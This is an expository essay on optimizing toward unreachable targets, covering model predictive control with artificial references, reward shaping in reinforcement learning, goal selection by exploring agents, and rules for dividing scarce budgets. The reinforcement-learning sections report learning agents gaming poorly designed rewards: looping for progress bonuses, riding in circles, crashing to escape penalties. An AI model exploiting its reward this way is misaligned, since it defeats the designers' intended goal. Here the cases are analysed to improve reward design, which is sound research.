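For some systems, the best response to an unreachable target is to keep changing state rather than settle into a steady one. Suppose a farmer wants 10 tons from a field every year, but the field yields 10 tons after a fallow year and only 4 if it was also planted the year before.

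| Plan | Yields | Average shortfall | Average squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant every year | 4, 4, 4, … | 6 | 36 |
| Plant every other year | 10, 0, 10, 0, … | 5 | 50 |

An optimizer that minimizes average shortfall alternates between 10 and nothing, while one that minimizes average squared shortfall plants every year. The measure of shortfall therefore determines both whether the system settles and where it settles.

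Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in the textbook *Model Predictive Control*, prove that if every plan must end at the best steady state, the controller's long-run average cost is no worse than the cost of staying there. At each step the controller could follow the rest of its old plan and add one step at the steady state, so it changes the plan only if the new one is at least as good. For many nonlinear systems, however, an oscillation has a lower average cost than the steady state. An optimizing controller can be expected to drive such a system away from a steady state where it would otherwise have stayed, which an operator might mistake for a fault.

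In a linear system with convex limits and a convex cost, no cycle has a lower average cost than the best steady state. The average of the states and inputs over a cycle is a steady state within the limits, and by convexity its cost is no higher than the cycle's average cost. The farmer's options are not convex, because the farmer either plants the field or leaves it fallow.

For nonlinear systems, Rawlings and colleagues use a condition called *strict dissipativity*. It requires a function of the state, like $8x$ in the heater example, that makes the rotated cost zero at the best steady state and positive elsewhere. If such a function exists, the controller settles at that steady state, under some technical conditions. It may still take an indirect route. In one of their examples, a controller that tracks the steady state goes straight there, while one that minimizes the economic cost takes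 a detour that costs less.

Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings note in *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC* that failure to settle may be acceptable in some applications, such as chemical reactors, and undesirable in others. They propose ways to force the system to settle that sacrifice some long-run performance.

### Letting the controller choose its own reference

Requiring a plan to end at the best steady state can leave the controller without a plan. From 8 degrees, full power halves the gap to 10 every hour but never closes it, so no finite plan ends at 10. The third design allows the plan to end at any reachable steady state, which acts as an *artificial reference*. With a three-hour plan, this reference can be as high as 9.75 degrees. An hour later the room can be at 9, and the reference can be as high as 9.875.

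Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, give the general form. With the weights left out, a controller that plans $N$ steps ahead minimizes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\bigl(|x_k - x_a|^2 + |u_k - u_a|^2\bigr) + V_o(y_a - y_r).$$

The planned states and inputs are $x_k$ and $u_k$. The artificial reference consists of a steady state $x_a$ and the input $u_a$ that holds the system there, and its output is $y_a$. The *offset cost* $V_o$ penalizes the difference between $y_a$ and the setpoint $y_r$. In the simplest version, the plan must end exactly at $x_a$.

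The setpoint appears only in the offset cost, so changing it cannot make a feasible plan infeasible. Limon and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a system that has two state variables and a controller that plans three steps ahead. The system is moving towards the setpoint $(4.9, 0.245)$ when an operator changes it to $(-4.9, 0.2)$. No three-step plan reaches the new setpoint, so an ordinary controller cannot compute a move. With an artificial reference, the controller can keep the old setpoint as a temporary target and then shift that target step by step towards the new one.

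The main convergence result, stated by Krupa and colleagues, is that the system settles at the reachable steady state that minimizes the offset cost, provided the model is exact, the offset cost is convex with a single best reachable point, and the controller starts with a feasible plan. If the setpoint is reachable, the system settles there.

*MPC for tracking with optimal closed-loop performance* (Ferramosca, Limon and colleagues, 2008) proves by contradiction that the controller can settle only at a steady state that minimizes the offset cost. Suppose it has settled at any other steady state. If it moves its reference a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards a steady state with a lower offset cost, the offset cost falls roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the cost of tracking the new reference is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the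 move lowers the total cost, so the controller would not have settled there.

### The offset cost decides how the system falls short

Ferramosca and colleagues test their controller on a simulated pump that feeds two connected tanks. In their linear model, the two levels at any steady state are within about 5 centimeters of each other. A setpoint of 1 meter in the first tank and 0.6 in the second is therefore unreachable. If we treat the steady levels as exactly equal and count a miss in either direction, the resting level depends on the offset cost as follows:

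| Offset cost | Resting level (meters) |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two misses | anything from 0.6 to 1 |
| Sum, with the second tank counted twice | 0.6 |
| Sum of squares | 0.8 |
| Sum of squares, with the second tank counted three times | 0.7 |
| Larger of the two misses | 0.8 |

The unweighted sum has no single best point, so the convergence result does not apply to it. In the simulation, the offset cost was the difference between the actual and desired total volumes, and this cost puts both levels at about 0.8. Giving the second tank more weight later in the run moved the levels to a new steady state that favored that tank. An engineer who adjusts an offset weight to make a controller respond faster may therefore also change where the system settles.

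An artificial reference has a drawback even when the setpoint is reachable. A squared offset cost barely penalizes small distances from the setpoint, so the controller may aim for a nearby reference that lowers the tracking cost. It then approaches the setpoint differently from an ordinary controller with the same tracking weights. Ferramosca and colleagues remove this difference by making the offset cost proportional to the distance, with a steep enough slope. In the tank example, the threshold slope was 14.66. At a slope of 14, the two controllers' costs differed by 0.0035, and above the threshold they differed only by rounding error.

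Getting as close as possible can also be dangerous if it puts the system right on a limit. Limon and colleagues give the example $x^+ = 2x + u$, with $u$ between −1 and 1. The input $u = -1$ holds the state at $x = 1$, but no allowed input can lower it, because the next state is $2 + u$, which is at least 1. Any other allowed input pushes the state above 1, after which it grows without bound. Designers therefore exclude steady states exactly on a limit, although the margin can be as small as they like. For the heater, this means settling just below 10.

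### Settling in the wrong place

All of these controllers use a model to find the closest steady state. When the setpoint is reachable, model error usually does little lasting harm, because the controller compares its predictions with measurements and corrects for the difference until the output matches the setpoint. *Conditions for which MPC fails to converge to the correct target* (Shead, Muske and Rossiter, 2008) shows that this correction can fail when the setpoint is unreachable.

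Their example has two inputs, each between −3 and 3, and a setpoint of $(-10, 50)$. At steady state, the outputs of the real system and of the model depend on the inputs through these matrices:

$$G_{\text{real}} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -4 \\ -4 & 6 \end{pmatrix},\qquad
G_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12.5 & -7.5 \\ 2.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices let us calculate where the system settles and where it should have settled:

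| | Inputs | Outputs | Distance from setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system settles | (1.6, 3) | (−2.3, 11.5) | 39.2 |
| Closest steady state | (−2.2, 3) | (−25.4, 26.9) | 27.7 |

The second input is at its limit in both rows, so only the first input is set wrongly. Lowering the first input by 1 would raise the second output by 4 and bring the system closer to the setpoint. The model instead predicts that this output would fall by 2.5, so the controller calculates no benefit from the change.

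An engineer cannot detect the error from the controller's own figures, because the system is steady and the measured outputs match the corrected predictions exactly. The remaining distance to the setpoint doesn't indicate an error either, since some distance is expected when the setpoint is unreachable. The engineer could find the problem by changing the first input slightly and checking whether the outputs move closer to the setpoint.

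How accurate the model must be depends on how many limits bind. With one input and one output, the model only has to get the direction of the input's effect right. With several variables and one binding limit, it has to get the slope of the corresponding edge of the feasible set exactly right, because the closest point on a flat edge shifts whenever the slope changes. With two or more binding limits, the closest point can be a corner, which remains closest for a range of slopes, so larger errors may do no harm. A model is also accurate enough if its matrix differs from the real one by a single positive factor.

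### Current practice

Controllers with artificial references now run on ordinary industrial hardware. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran on a Siemens programmable logic controller, a rugged factory computer with limited processing power. It controlled a simulated chemical reactor and took a few seconds to compute each move.

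The convergence guarantee holds when the model is exact and there are no disturbances. Otherwise, the reactor may break its limits or miss a reachable setpoint, or the controller may have no feasible plan. Gracia and colleagues address each problem separately. Safety margins keep the planned states away from the limits, and a disturbance estimate corrects the reference. *Soft constraints*, which the controller can violate at a penalty, ensure that it always has a plan.

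Even with the disturbance estimate, the controller still relies on its model to decide which steady state is closest when a limit binds, so the problem that Shead and colleagues found remains. If the safety margins are too small, the reactor may exceed its real limits. If they are too large, a setpoint that the reactor could have reached may fall outside the limits that the controller uses, and the controller then settles short of it.

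## Rewarding a learning agent for getting closer

The controllers that steer towards a setpoint use a model of the system to plan. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent typically has no model and learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some *state*, such as a square on a grid. It chooses an *action*, such as a move to the next square, and receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The best policy has the highest expected return. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$.

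An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may never reach it if it starts out moving at random, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The agents succeeded 2.3 percent of the time without shaping and 97.6 percent of the time with a shaping reward that a language model had written and revised.

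Shaping can also change which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, describe a cyclist on a line of four positions that leads to a goal. The last move, into the goal, earns 100, and all other moves cost 1. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move except the last. Moving forward and then back earns $2 - 1 = 1$, so without discounting the cyclist does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Similarly, in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalize it for cycling away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

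### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to take back the bonus when the agent retreats. The designer gives each state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which is usually higher closer to the goal, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the cyclist's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward earns a bonus of 3 and a move back costs an extra 3, so going back and forth no longer pays.

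Their theorem is that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are best. To prove it, add up the shaping rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as the added terms did in the heater's rotated cost. If the path never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Shaping then changes every policy's return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop.

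The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out that Porteus had published a similar result in 1975. The theorem assumes a fixed potential, but many current systems change it during training, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) emphasizes. The terms still cancel if the system scores each state with the potential in use when the agent visits it.

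Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about how actions lead to new states, potential-based shaping is the only added reward that is sure to preserve the best policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that the converse still holds if the designer knows that some moves are impossible. The proof requires only that when two different states can follow the same state, the agent might be able to choose between them.

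The reason is roughly as follows. Suppose all endless paths from any given state $s$ collect the same discounted bonus, $G(s)$. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ must then be $G(s) - \gamma G(s')$, which is potential-based with $\Phi = -G$. Now suppose instead that two paths from the same state collect different amounts. In some environment, the agent can choose between them, and the original reward favors the path with the smaller bonus, but by less than the difference between the bonuses. Adding the bonus then reverses the agent's choice.

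A designer who knows the environment can also safely use some bonuses that are not potential-based. For example, a bonus for an action that is already the best one does no harm. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such bonuses exist in any non-trivial environment.

### When the agent cannot reach the goal

By the telescoping sum, shaping gives every policy the same return from a given start when the goal is out of reach and nothing else earns a reward. Suppose an agent starts 5 squares from a goal behind a wall and can get no closer than 1 square. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The original reward is always zero, so over an endless future the agent's return is $-\Phi(s_0) = 5$ whether it walks up to the wall, stays put or walks away.

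The agent earns about 1 for each step towards the goal and loses about 1 for each step away, but it also earns $(1 - \gamma)d$ for each step it stands still at distance $d$. This reward grows with distance, which is why the returns tie. An agent that retreats to distance 9 loses about 3.65 on the way and then collects 0.09 per step forever. Those later rewards are worth about 8.65 at the start, so its return is also 5.

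Any other reward, however small, determines which policy is best. If each move carries a penalty of 0.001, the best policy is to stand still at distance 5, even if the designer added the shaping to make the agent approach the target. This result is consistent with the theorem.

The tie also depends on discounting, though any $\gamma$ below 1 is enough. With $\gamma = 1$, standing still earns nothing, and the total is how much closer the agent has come to the target since the start. That is 4 for the agent at the wall, 0 for the one that stays put and −4 for the one that retreats to distance 9. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the agent never reaches a final state.

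Training usually runs in episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, so the final potential does not vanish. After $T$ steps the return is $5 - \gamma^T d_T$, where $d_T$ is the final distance. The best policy is therefore to end as close to the goal as possible by any route, even if the agent wanders for most of the episode and approaches only at the end. The advantage of ending close shrinks as episodes get longer. Ending at distance 1 instead of 9 adds 6.5 to the return in a 20-step episode, but only 0.05 in a 500-step episode.

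Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treats the leftover potential as a fault because it can change which policy is best. In his example, an agent chooses between two exits, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaped rewards are about 110 and 990, so the agent takes the exit with no reward. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in. This is right for reachable goals, but for an unreachable goal it brings back the tie, because only the leftover potential made ending close better than ending far away.

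### Penalizing distance at every step

A designer who wants the agent to get as close as possible can instead set the reward at each step to minus the current distance. This penalty is not potential-based, and it does rank the ways of falling short. The table gives the returns of the three behaviors, assuming that the agents that move walk for four steps.

| Behavior | Potential-based shaping, endless | Potential-based shaping, 20 steps | Distance penalty, endless |
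|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to distance 1 and stay | 5 | 4.2 | −106 |
| Stay at distance 5 | 5 | 0.9 | −500 |
| Walk to distance 9 and stay | 5 | −2.4 | −894 |

The distance penalty gives the agent a reason to approach quickly and then stay close, like a controller that keeps measuring its error from an unreachable setpoint. But the penalty can also produce bad behavior.

If the designer uses straight-line distance, an agent may press against a wall even when there is a way around it. Suppose the agent is at the wall, 1 square from the goal. Staying there forever gives a total discounted penalty of $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. A detour that keeps it 5 squares from the goal for 20 steps gives a penalty of about 91, with no further penalty once it reaches the goal, so the detour is better. If the detour took 25 steps, the penalty would be about 111, and pressing against the wall would be the best policy.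 So even when an agent can reach the goal, it may get the most reward by acting as if it can't.

Measuring distance along the shortest open path removes this problem when such a path exists. When no open path reaches the target, this distance has no finite value, so the designer needs another measure.

The agent may also end the episode to escape the penalty. Staying at distance 1 forever adds up to a total penalty of 100. If the agent can end the episode by crashing, with a one-off penalty of 50, it does better to crash. This is why a crash penalty that works in testing can fail later. If the goal is reachable and 5 steps away, walking there brings a total penalty of only about 10, so a crash penalty of 50 is enough to deter crashing. If someone then blocks the path at distance 1, the total penalty for not crashing rises to 106, and the same crash penalty is no longer enough.

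Potential-based shaping does not create this incentive if the designer follows Grześ and sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Crashing and staying then have the same shaped return, so any crash penalty makes crashing worse than staying.

Making the rewards positive discourages the agent from crashing, but it can also discourage it from reaching the goal. If the agent earns 10 minus its distance at each step, waiting at distance 1 is worth 900, which it would lose by crashing. If reaching the goal also ends the episode, the agent would lose the 900 by arriving too, so a reward of 100 for arrival would not be enough to make it finish. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated bonuses of this kind can favor longer episodes.

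### Getting stuck while learning

Even if reaching the goal is the best policy, a learning agent may not find that policy. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Keeping Your Distance* with a reward given mostly at the end of an episode. The agent received 1 if it reached the goal and minus its remaining distance if it did not, so reaching the goal was always the best outcome.

In one test, the agent had up to 50 steps to move through a two-dimensional maze and was given its own coordinates and those of the goal. In another, a simulated four-legged robot had up to 500 steps to get from one end of a U-shaped maze to the other. In both mazes, the agents trained on the distance reward failed in all five runs. In the first, they consistently followed a corridor at the top. To reach a goal round a corner, an agent must first move away from it. The failed attempts that would eventually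 reveal the way round earn less reward than trips that end closer to the goal.

The same thing can happen without walls. In another test, an agent had to reproduce a black-and-white pattern on a 13-by-13 grid by switching squares on and off. The reward depended on the number of wrong squares. Early in training, the agent switched squares at random, which usually added errors, so it soon learned to leave them all alone. In a building task in the video game Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

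Trott and colleagues proposed a method called Sibling Rivalry. It runs the agent twice from the same start with the same goal $g$. If a run fails, its reward is

$$\min\bigl[0,\; -d(s, g) + d(s, \bar g)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is where the run ended, $\bar g$ is where the other run ended and $d$ is distance. The second term encourages the two runs to end in different places, so the agent does not settle in a dead end. With this method the agent found the goal in all five runs in both mazes.

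Sibling Rivalry looks unsuitable for a goal that may be unreachable. By the triangle inequality, the reward for a failed run is at least $-d(\bar g, g)$, and a run gets exactly this minimum if it ends in the same place as the other run. If the other run ended at the closest reachable point, ending there too earns the lowest possible reward, so the method pushes the agent away from the outcome the designer would want. Discouraging the agent from settling anywhere short of the goal is only right if the agent can reach the goal.

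### An unchanged optimum, but different learning

Trott and colleagues did not use potential-based shaping, so their experiments don't show whether it avoids these traps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this directly in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. An agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid to the opposite corner within 324 steps. A line of lava with a single opening lay across the grid, and entering the lava ended the episode without a reward. An easier version had a wall instead of lava. The map changed every episode, and the agent had no memory and saw only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around it.

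The two researchers registered their main comparisons in advance and trained 160 agents, ten per condition, with a widely used algorithm called PPO. They compared the task reward alone with two potentials, based on straight-line distance and on the shortest path around obstacles. As a control, they paid a bonus for getting closer and charged nothing for moving away. The results for the lava grid with the larger view were:

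| Reward in training | Average success during training | Final success | Deaths early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 56% | 76% | 23% |
| With straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 53% |
| With shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 29% |
| With bonus for getting closer | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The shortest-path potential helped because the agents' main difficulty was finding the opening. Agents trained on the task reward alone had not crossed the lava line in 88 percent of the episodes in which they ran out of time. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was statistically borderline with the larger view and clearer with the smaller one. The straight-line potential did not differ reliably from no shaping.

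All 20 agents trained with the one-sided bonus, ten on each grid, failed and went in loops, like the cyclist. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that repeating this forever is worth about 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1 before shaping.

Deaths rose because the shaping rule sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Elsewhere the potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start, so halfway to the goal the potential based on straight-line distance is −0.5. Stepping into the lava there raises the potential to zero and gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy. But PPO learns from single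 steps and short stretches, and early in training the step into the lava looks good.

With the smaller view, shaping also did harm on the grid with the wall. All ten agents learned the task without shaping, but with the shortest-path potential, three of ten never did and instead looped until time ran out. In these three runs, an episode that timed out earned more total undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal (about 2.5 to 2.8 against 2.1). An obvious possible cause is the reward for standing still at a distance. To test this, the researchers turned that reward into a penalty by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the cause remains unknown. The study covers only two small grids and one set of training parameters, and the last test was not planned in advance.

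These side effects matter more when the goal is out of reach. The shaped returns then tie, so the agent's behavior depends on how it learns. Many learners keep an estimate of the return that each action will bring. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if its estimates started at the potential. If the goal is unreachable and nothing else earns a reward, the correct unshaped estimate is zero everywhere, so training gradually erases the potential from its estimates. An agent may head for the goal at first and lose that tendency as it trains.

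Adjusting a bonus so that it leaves the best policies unchanged can also make it less useful. Forbes and colleagues tested three existing methods of doing this on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents often train with an extra reward for novelty. None of the three did better than the unadjusted novelty bonus. The team's own method did. It uses the agent's estimates to correct the bonus only where the bonus would change a decision.

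### Agents that choose their own goals

Some agents explore by setting their own goals and practicing them. Unlike an agent with an assigned goal, such an agent can drop an impossible goal, but it first has to recognize that the goal is impossible.

A rule that favors novelty can keep choosing unreachable goals, because places the agent cannot get to stay unfamiliar. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts each episode in one of two rooms with no door between them. It rarely starts in the second room, so the least-visited squares are there. When it starts in the first room, a novelty rule picks one of those squares, and the agent walks to the wall and stops. A rule that favors the most reachable goal fails in the opposite way, by picking the square the agent is already on.

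Their method multiplies the two considerations. A goal's score is the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to reach it, divided by the number of earlier visits. The first factor is zero for an unreachable goal. The table compares this product with the sum of the two factors, for $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Candidate goal | Earlier visits | Reachability | Sum | Product |
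|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps away | 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50 steps away | 5 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| In the other room | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The sum selects the unreachable square, and the product selects the distant but reachable one. A designer could fix the sum by giving novelty less weight, but the right weight varies between environments.

The agent learns the reachability factor from experience and makes mistakes, so it drops a goal if its reachability estimate falls below the value at the time it chose the goal. This also helps if the agent wanders into a place it can't leave and its goal becomes unreachable mid-episode. Yang and colleagues ran 20 trials per environment. In two grid worlds where they knew exactly which squares the agent could reach, the reachability factor cut the selection of unreachable goals to about an eighth of the rate under novelty alone. The method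 is less useful for agents that learn from camera images, where almost every view is new and visit counts mean little.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses *learning progress*, the change in the agent's success rate on a goal over recent training. An agent that always fails or always succeeds at a goal makes no progress on it, so it has no reason to keep practicing it.

The test used a small language model as the agent in a text-based world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80 percent were impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water for the plants that its prey would need. The hardest achievable goals, which involved growing a carnivore, made up only 0.1 percent. The agent can't practice every goal often enough to measure progress on each, so a second copy of the language model learns to predict the agent's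 success and applies what it learns to similar goals.

After 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method, this agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on every type of possible goal. Agents that chose goals at random, or tracked progress on each goal separately, did not. An agent given expert-made groups of similar goals learned even faster, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which made them easy to discard. Gaven and colleagues have the agent choose some goals at random throughout training, with the random share falling from 100 percent to 20 percent. Because 80 percent of goals are impossible, the agent still spends roughly 16 percent of its practice on them at the end.

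Without that random practice, the agent could give up too early on a possible goal, because one it has not begun to master looks the same as an impossible one, with zero success and zero progress. At the end of training in the examined run, the predictor still grouped a few of the carnivore goals with the impossible ones.

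## When other players share or block the target

Other people react to a target, whereas a maze stays the same whatever goal a learning agent pursues. A department that knows how the treasurer divides the budget can inflate its request, and an opponent in a repeated game can choose moves that keep the results away from the target.

### Dividing too little among too many claims

Economists use the term *claims problem* for dividing a sum of money, the *estate*, among people whose claims add up to more than the estate. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the formal study of such problems to a 1982 paper by O'Neill, but some of the rules are far older. A rule must hand out the whole estate, and no award may be negative or exceed the claim. The main rules are:

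- *Proportional*, which Thomson credits to Aristotle: everyone gets the same fraction of their claim.
- *Equal awards*, from the twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides: everyone gets the same amount, but nobody gets more than they claimed.
- *Equal losses*, also from Maimonides: everyone loses the same amount, but nobody's award falls below zero.
- *Talmudic*, which Aumann and Maschler formulated in 1985: if the estate is less than half the total claims, apply equal awards to half of each claim. Otherwise give everyone half their claim and divide the rest by applying equal losses to the other halves.

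For claims of 100, 200 and 300 on an estate of 200, they give:

| Rule | Awards | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | (33, 67, 100) | 67, 133, 200 |
| Equal awards | (67, 67, 67) | 33, 133, 233 |
| Equal losses | (0, 50, 150) | 100, 150, 150 |
| Talmudic | (50, 75, 75) | 50, 125, 225 |

The Talmud contains this very case, with three widows as the claimants, and awards them 50, 75 and 75.

The equal-losses awards are the same as the treasurer's Euclidean division in money. Izquierdo and Rafels (2024), in *An egalitarian approach for the adjudication of conflicting claims*, prove that this is always so: the equal-losses rule selects the division closest to the claims in Euclidean distance. To see why, suppose one claimant loses $\ell_i$, another loses a smaller amount $\ell_j$, and the second claimant's award is positive. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the second to the first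 changes the sum of squared losses by

$$-2\varepsilon(\ell_i - \ell_j) + 2\varepsilon^2,$$

which is negative if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. So in the closest division, everyone who gets anything has the same loss, and nobody has a larger one. That is the equal-losses rule.

The proportional rule minimizes a weighted version of the same distance, with each squared loss divided by the claim. Dividing by the square of the claim instead gives the Euclidean distance in percentages, which produced $(71, 86, 43)$. The proportional rule therefore falls between measuring losses in money and measuring them in percentages.

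The Talmudic rule does not fit this pattern. If a rule selects the division closest to a fixed point, the difference between two people's awards stays the same as the estate changes, as long as both get something and neither is paid in full. With claims of 100 and 200, the Talmudic rule divides an estate of 60 into 30 and 30, but an estate of 150 into 50 and 100. The difference grows from 0 to 50, so no single point can produce both divisions.

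### Who gains from exaggerating

If the third department raises its claim from 300 to 400, the awards become:

| Rule | Third claim 300 | Third claim 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | (33, 67, 100) | (29, 57, 114) |
| Equal awards | (67, 67, 67) | (67, 67, 67) |
| Equal losses | (0, 50, 150) | (0, 0, 200) |
| Talmudic | (50, 75, 75) | (50, 75, 75) |

Under equal losses, the third department gains 50 and the second gets nothing. The second can undo this by raising its claim to 300, but the third can then claim 500. If the treasurer caps all claims at 1,000 and every department claims the maximum, all four rules give each department 67. Equal awards would have produced the same division from the honest claims.

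Few rules penalize exaggerated claims. Thomson lists *claims monotonicity*, the requirement that a larger claim never reduce the claimant's own award, among the desirable properties of a rule and notes that such properties are easy to satisfy. A rule with this property can decline to reward an inflated claim but cannot penalize it.

Equal awards comes closest to removing the incentive to inflate claims. A claimant who gets less than their claim cannot get more by claiming more, because the common award does not depend on how far the claim exceeds it. Only a claimant who already gets their full claim could gain this way, and they would end up with more than they need. However, the rule largely ignores need, so the department that needs 300 gets the same 67 as the one that needs 100.

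The Talmudic rule gives weaker protection. It satisfies *claims truncation invariance*, meaning that reducing any claim larger than the estate to the size of the estate does not change the awards. The third department therefore gains nothing by claiming 400. But the first department can raise its award from 50 to 67 by claiming 200 instead of 100.

A treasurer who prefers another rule can cap each claim at 200 before applying it. Equal losses then gives $(0, 100, 100)$, however much the third department requests above 200. Smaller lies can still work here too, since the first department can raise its award from zero to 67 by claiming 200. The cap also costs the third department 50, even if its claim of 300 was honest.

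Another approach is to protect claimants who do not exaggerate. Thomson describes a "reasonable lower bound", which guarantees each of $n$ claimants at least $1/n$ of their claim or of the estate, whichever is smaller. For the three departments, the guaranteed amounts are 33, 67 and 67. Each depends only on the department's own claim and the estate, so other departments cannot reduce it by exaggerating. Equal awards and the Talmudic rule satisfy the bound. Equal losses violates it by giving the first department nothing. The proportional rule just meets it when the claims are honest, but when the third department claims 400, the other two receive less than their guaranteed amounts.

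With two claimants, this bound and a matching one for losses together determine the division. If the claims are 100 and 300 and the estate is 200, the first claimant must get at least 50, which is half of the claim. The claims exceed the estate by 200, and the first claimant must also lose at least 50. The first claimant therefore gets exactly 50, as under the Talmudic rule.

A drawback of the Talmudic rule is that when the budget shrinks during the year, the result depends on whether the treasurer starts from the original claims or from the awards already promised. Suppose the budget falls from 300 to 200 after the treasurer has promised $(50, 100, 150)$. Treating these promises as the new claims gives $(25, 62.5, 112.5)$, while starting again from the original claims gives $(50, 75, 75)$. Equal losses gives $(0, 50, 150)$ either way, because cutting everyone equally twice has the same effect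 as one larger cut. Rubinstein and Zhou's result that no rule is path independent covers constraints of every kind, but choosing the closest division is path independent for successive cuts to a single budget.

### Bargaining with claims

In a claims problem, one unit taken from one person is always one unit for somebody else. Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, studied a more general setting with three ingredients:

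- a feasible set $S$ of combinations of utility, the value that each person puts on the outcome;
- a *disagreement point* $d$ in $S$, which is what each person gets if the talks fail;
- a *claims point* $c$ outside $S$, which is what each person thinks they should get.

Their *proportional solution* is the last feasible point on the straight line from $d$ to $c$. For example, suppose two partners can agree on any amounts with $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 12$, so that at the limit, each extra unit for the second partner leaves two fewer for the first. If the talks fail, the first partner has 4 and the second has nothing, so $d = (4, 0)$. They claim 8 and 6, so $c = (8, 6)$. The solution is $(6, 3)$, which gives each partner half of the gain they claimed over $d$.

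Lombardi and Yoshihara (2008), in *Alternative Characterizations of the Proportional Solution for Nonconvex Bargaining Problems with Claims*, restate the four axioms that single out this solution:

- *Weak Pareto optimality*: no feasible outcome is better for everyone.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same from everyone's position, everyone gets the same.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or the zero point of someone's utility does not change the real outcome.
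- *Monotonicity*: if $S$ grows while $d$ and $c$ stay the same, nobody becomes worse off.

Scale invariance rules out Euclidean projection. The feasible point closest to the partners' claims is $(6.4, 2.8)$. If we measure the second partner's utility in units half as large, the claims become $(8, 12)$ and the closest point becomes $(4, 8)$, which is $(4, 4)$ in the old units. The proportional solution is $(6, 3)$ in the old units either way.

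The proof that the axioms leave only one solution compares $S$ with two symmetric sets, one inside $S$ and one containing it. Scale invariance lets us set $d = (0, 0)$ and $c = (1, 1)$, so the proportional solution is some point $(a, a)$. The smaller set contains every outcome that is no better than $(a, a)$, $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. By symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, its solution is $(a, a)$. This set lies inside $S$ if each claim is attainable on its own and people can always accept less, so by monotonicity everyone gets at least $a$ in $S$. The larger set contains every outcome, up to some high limit, in which at least one person gets no more than $a$. Its solution is also $(a, a)$, and it contains $S$, so nobody gets more than $a$ in $S$.

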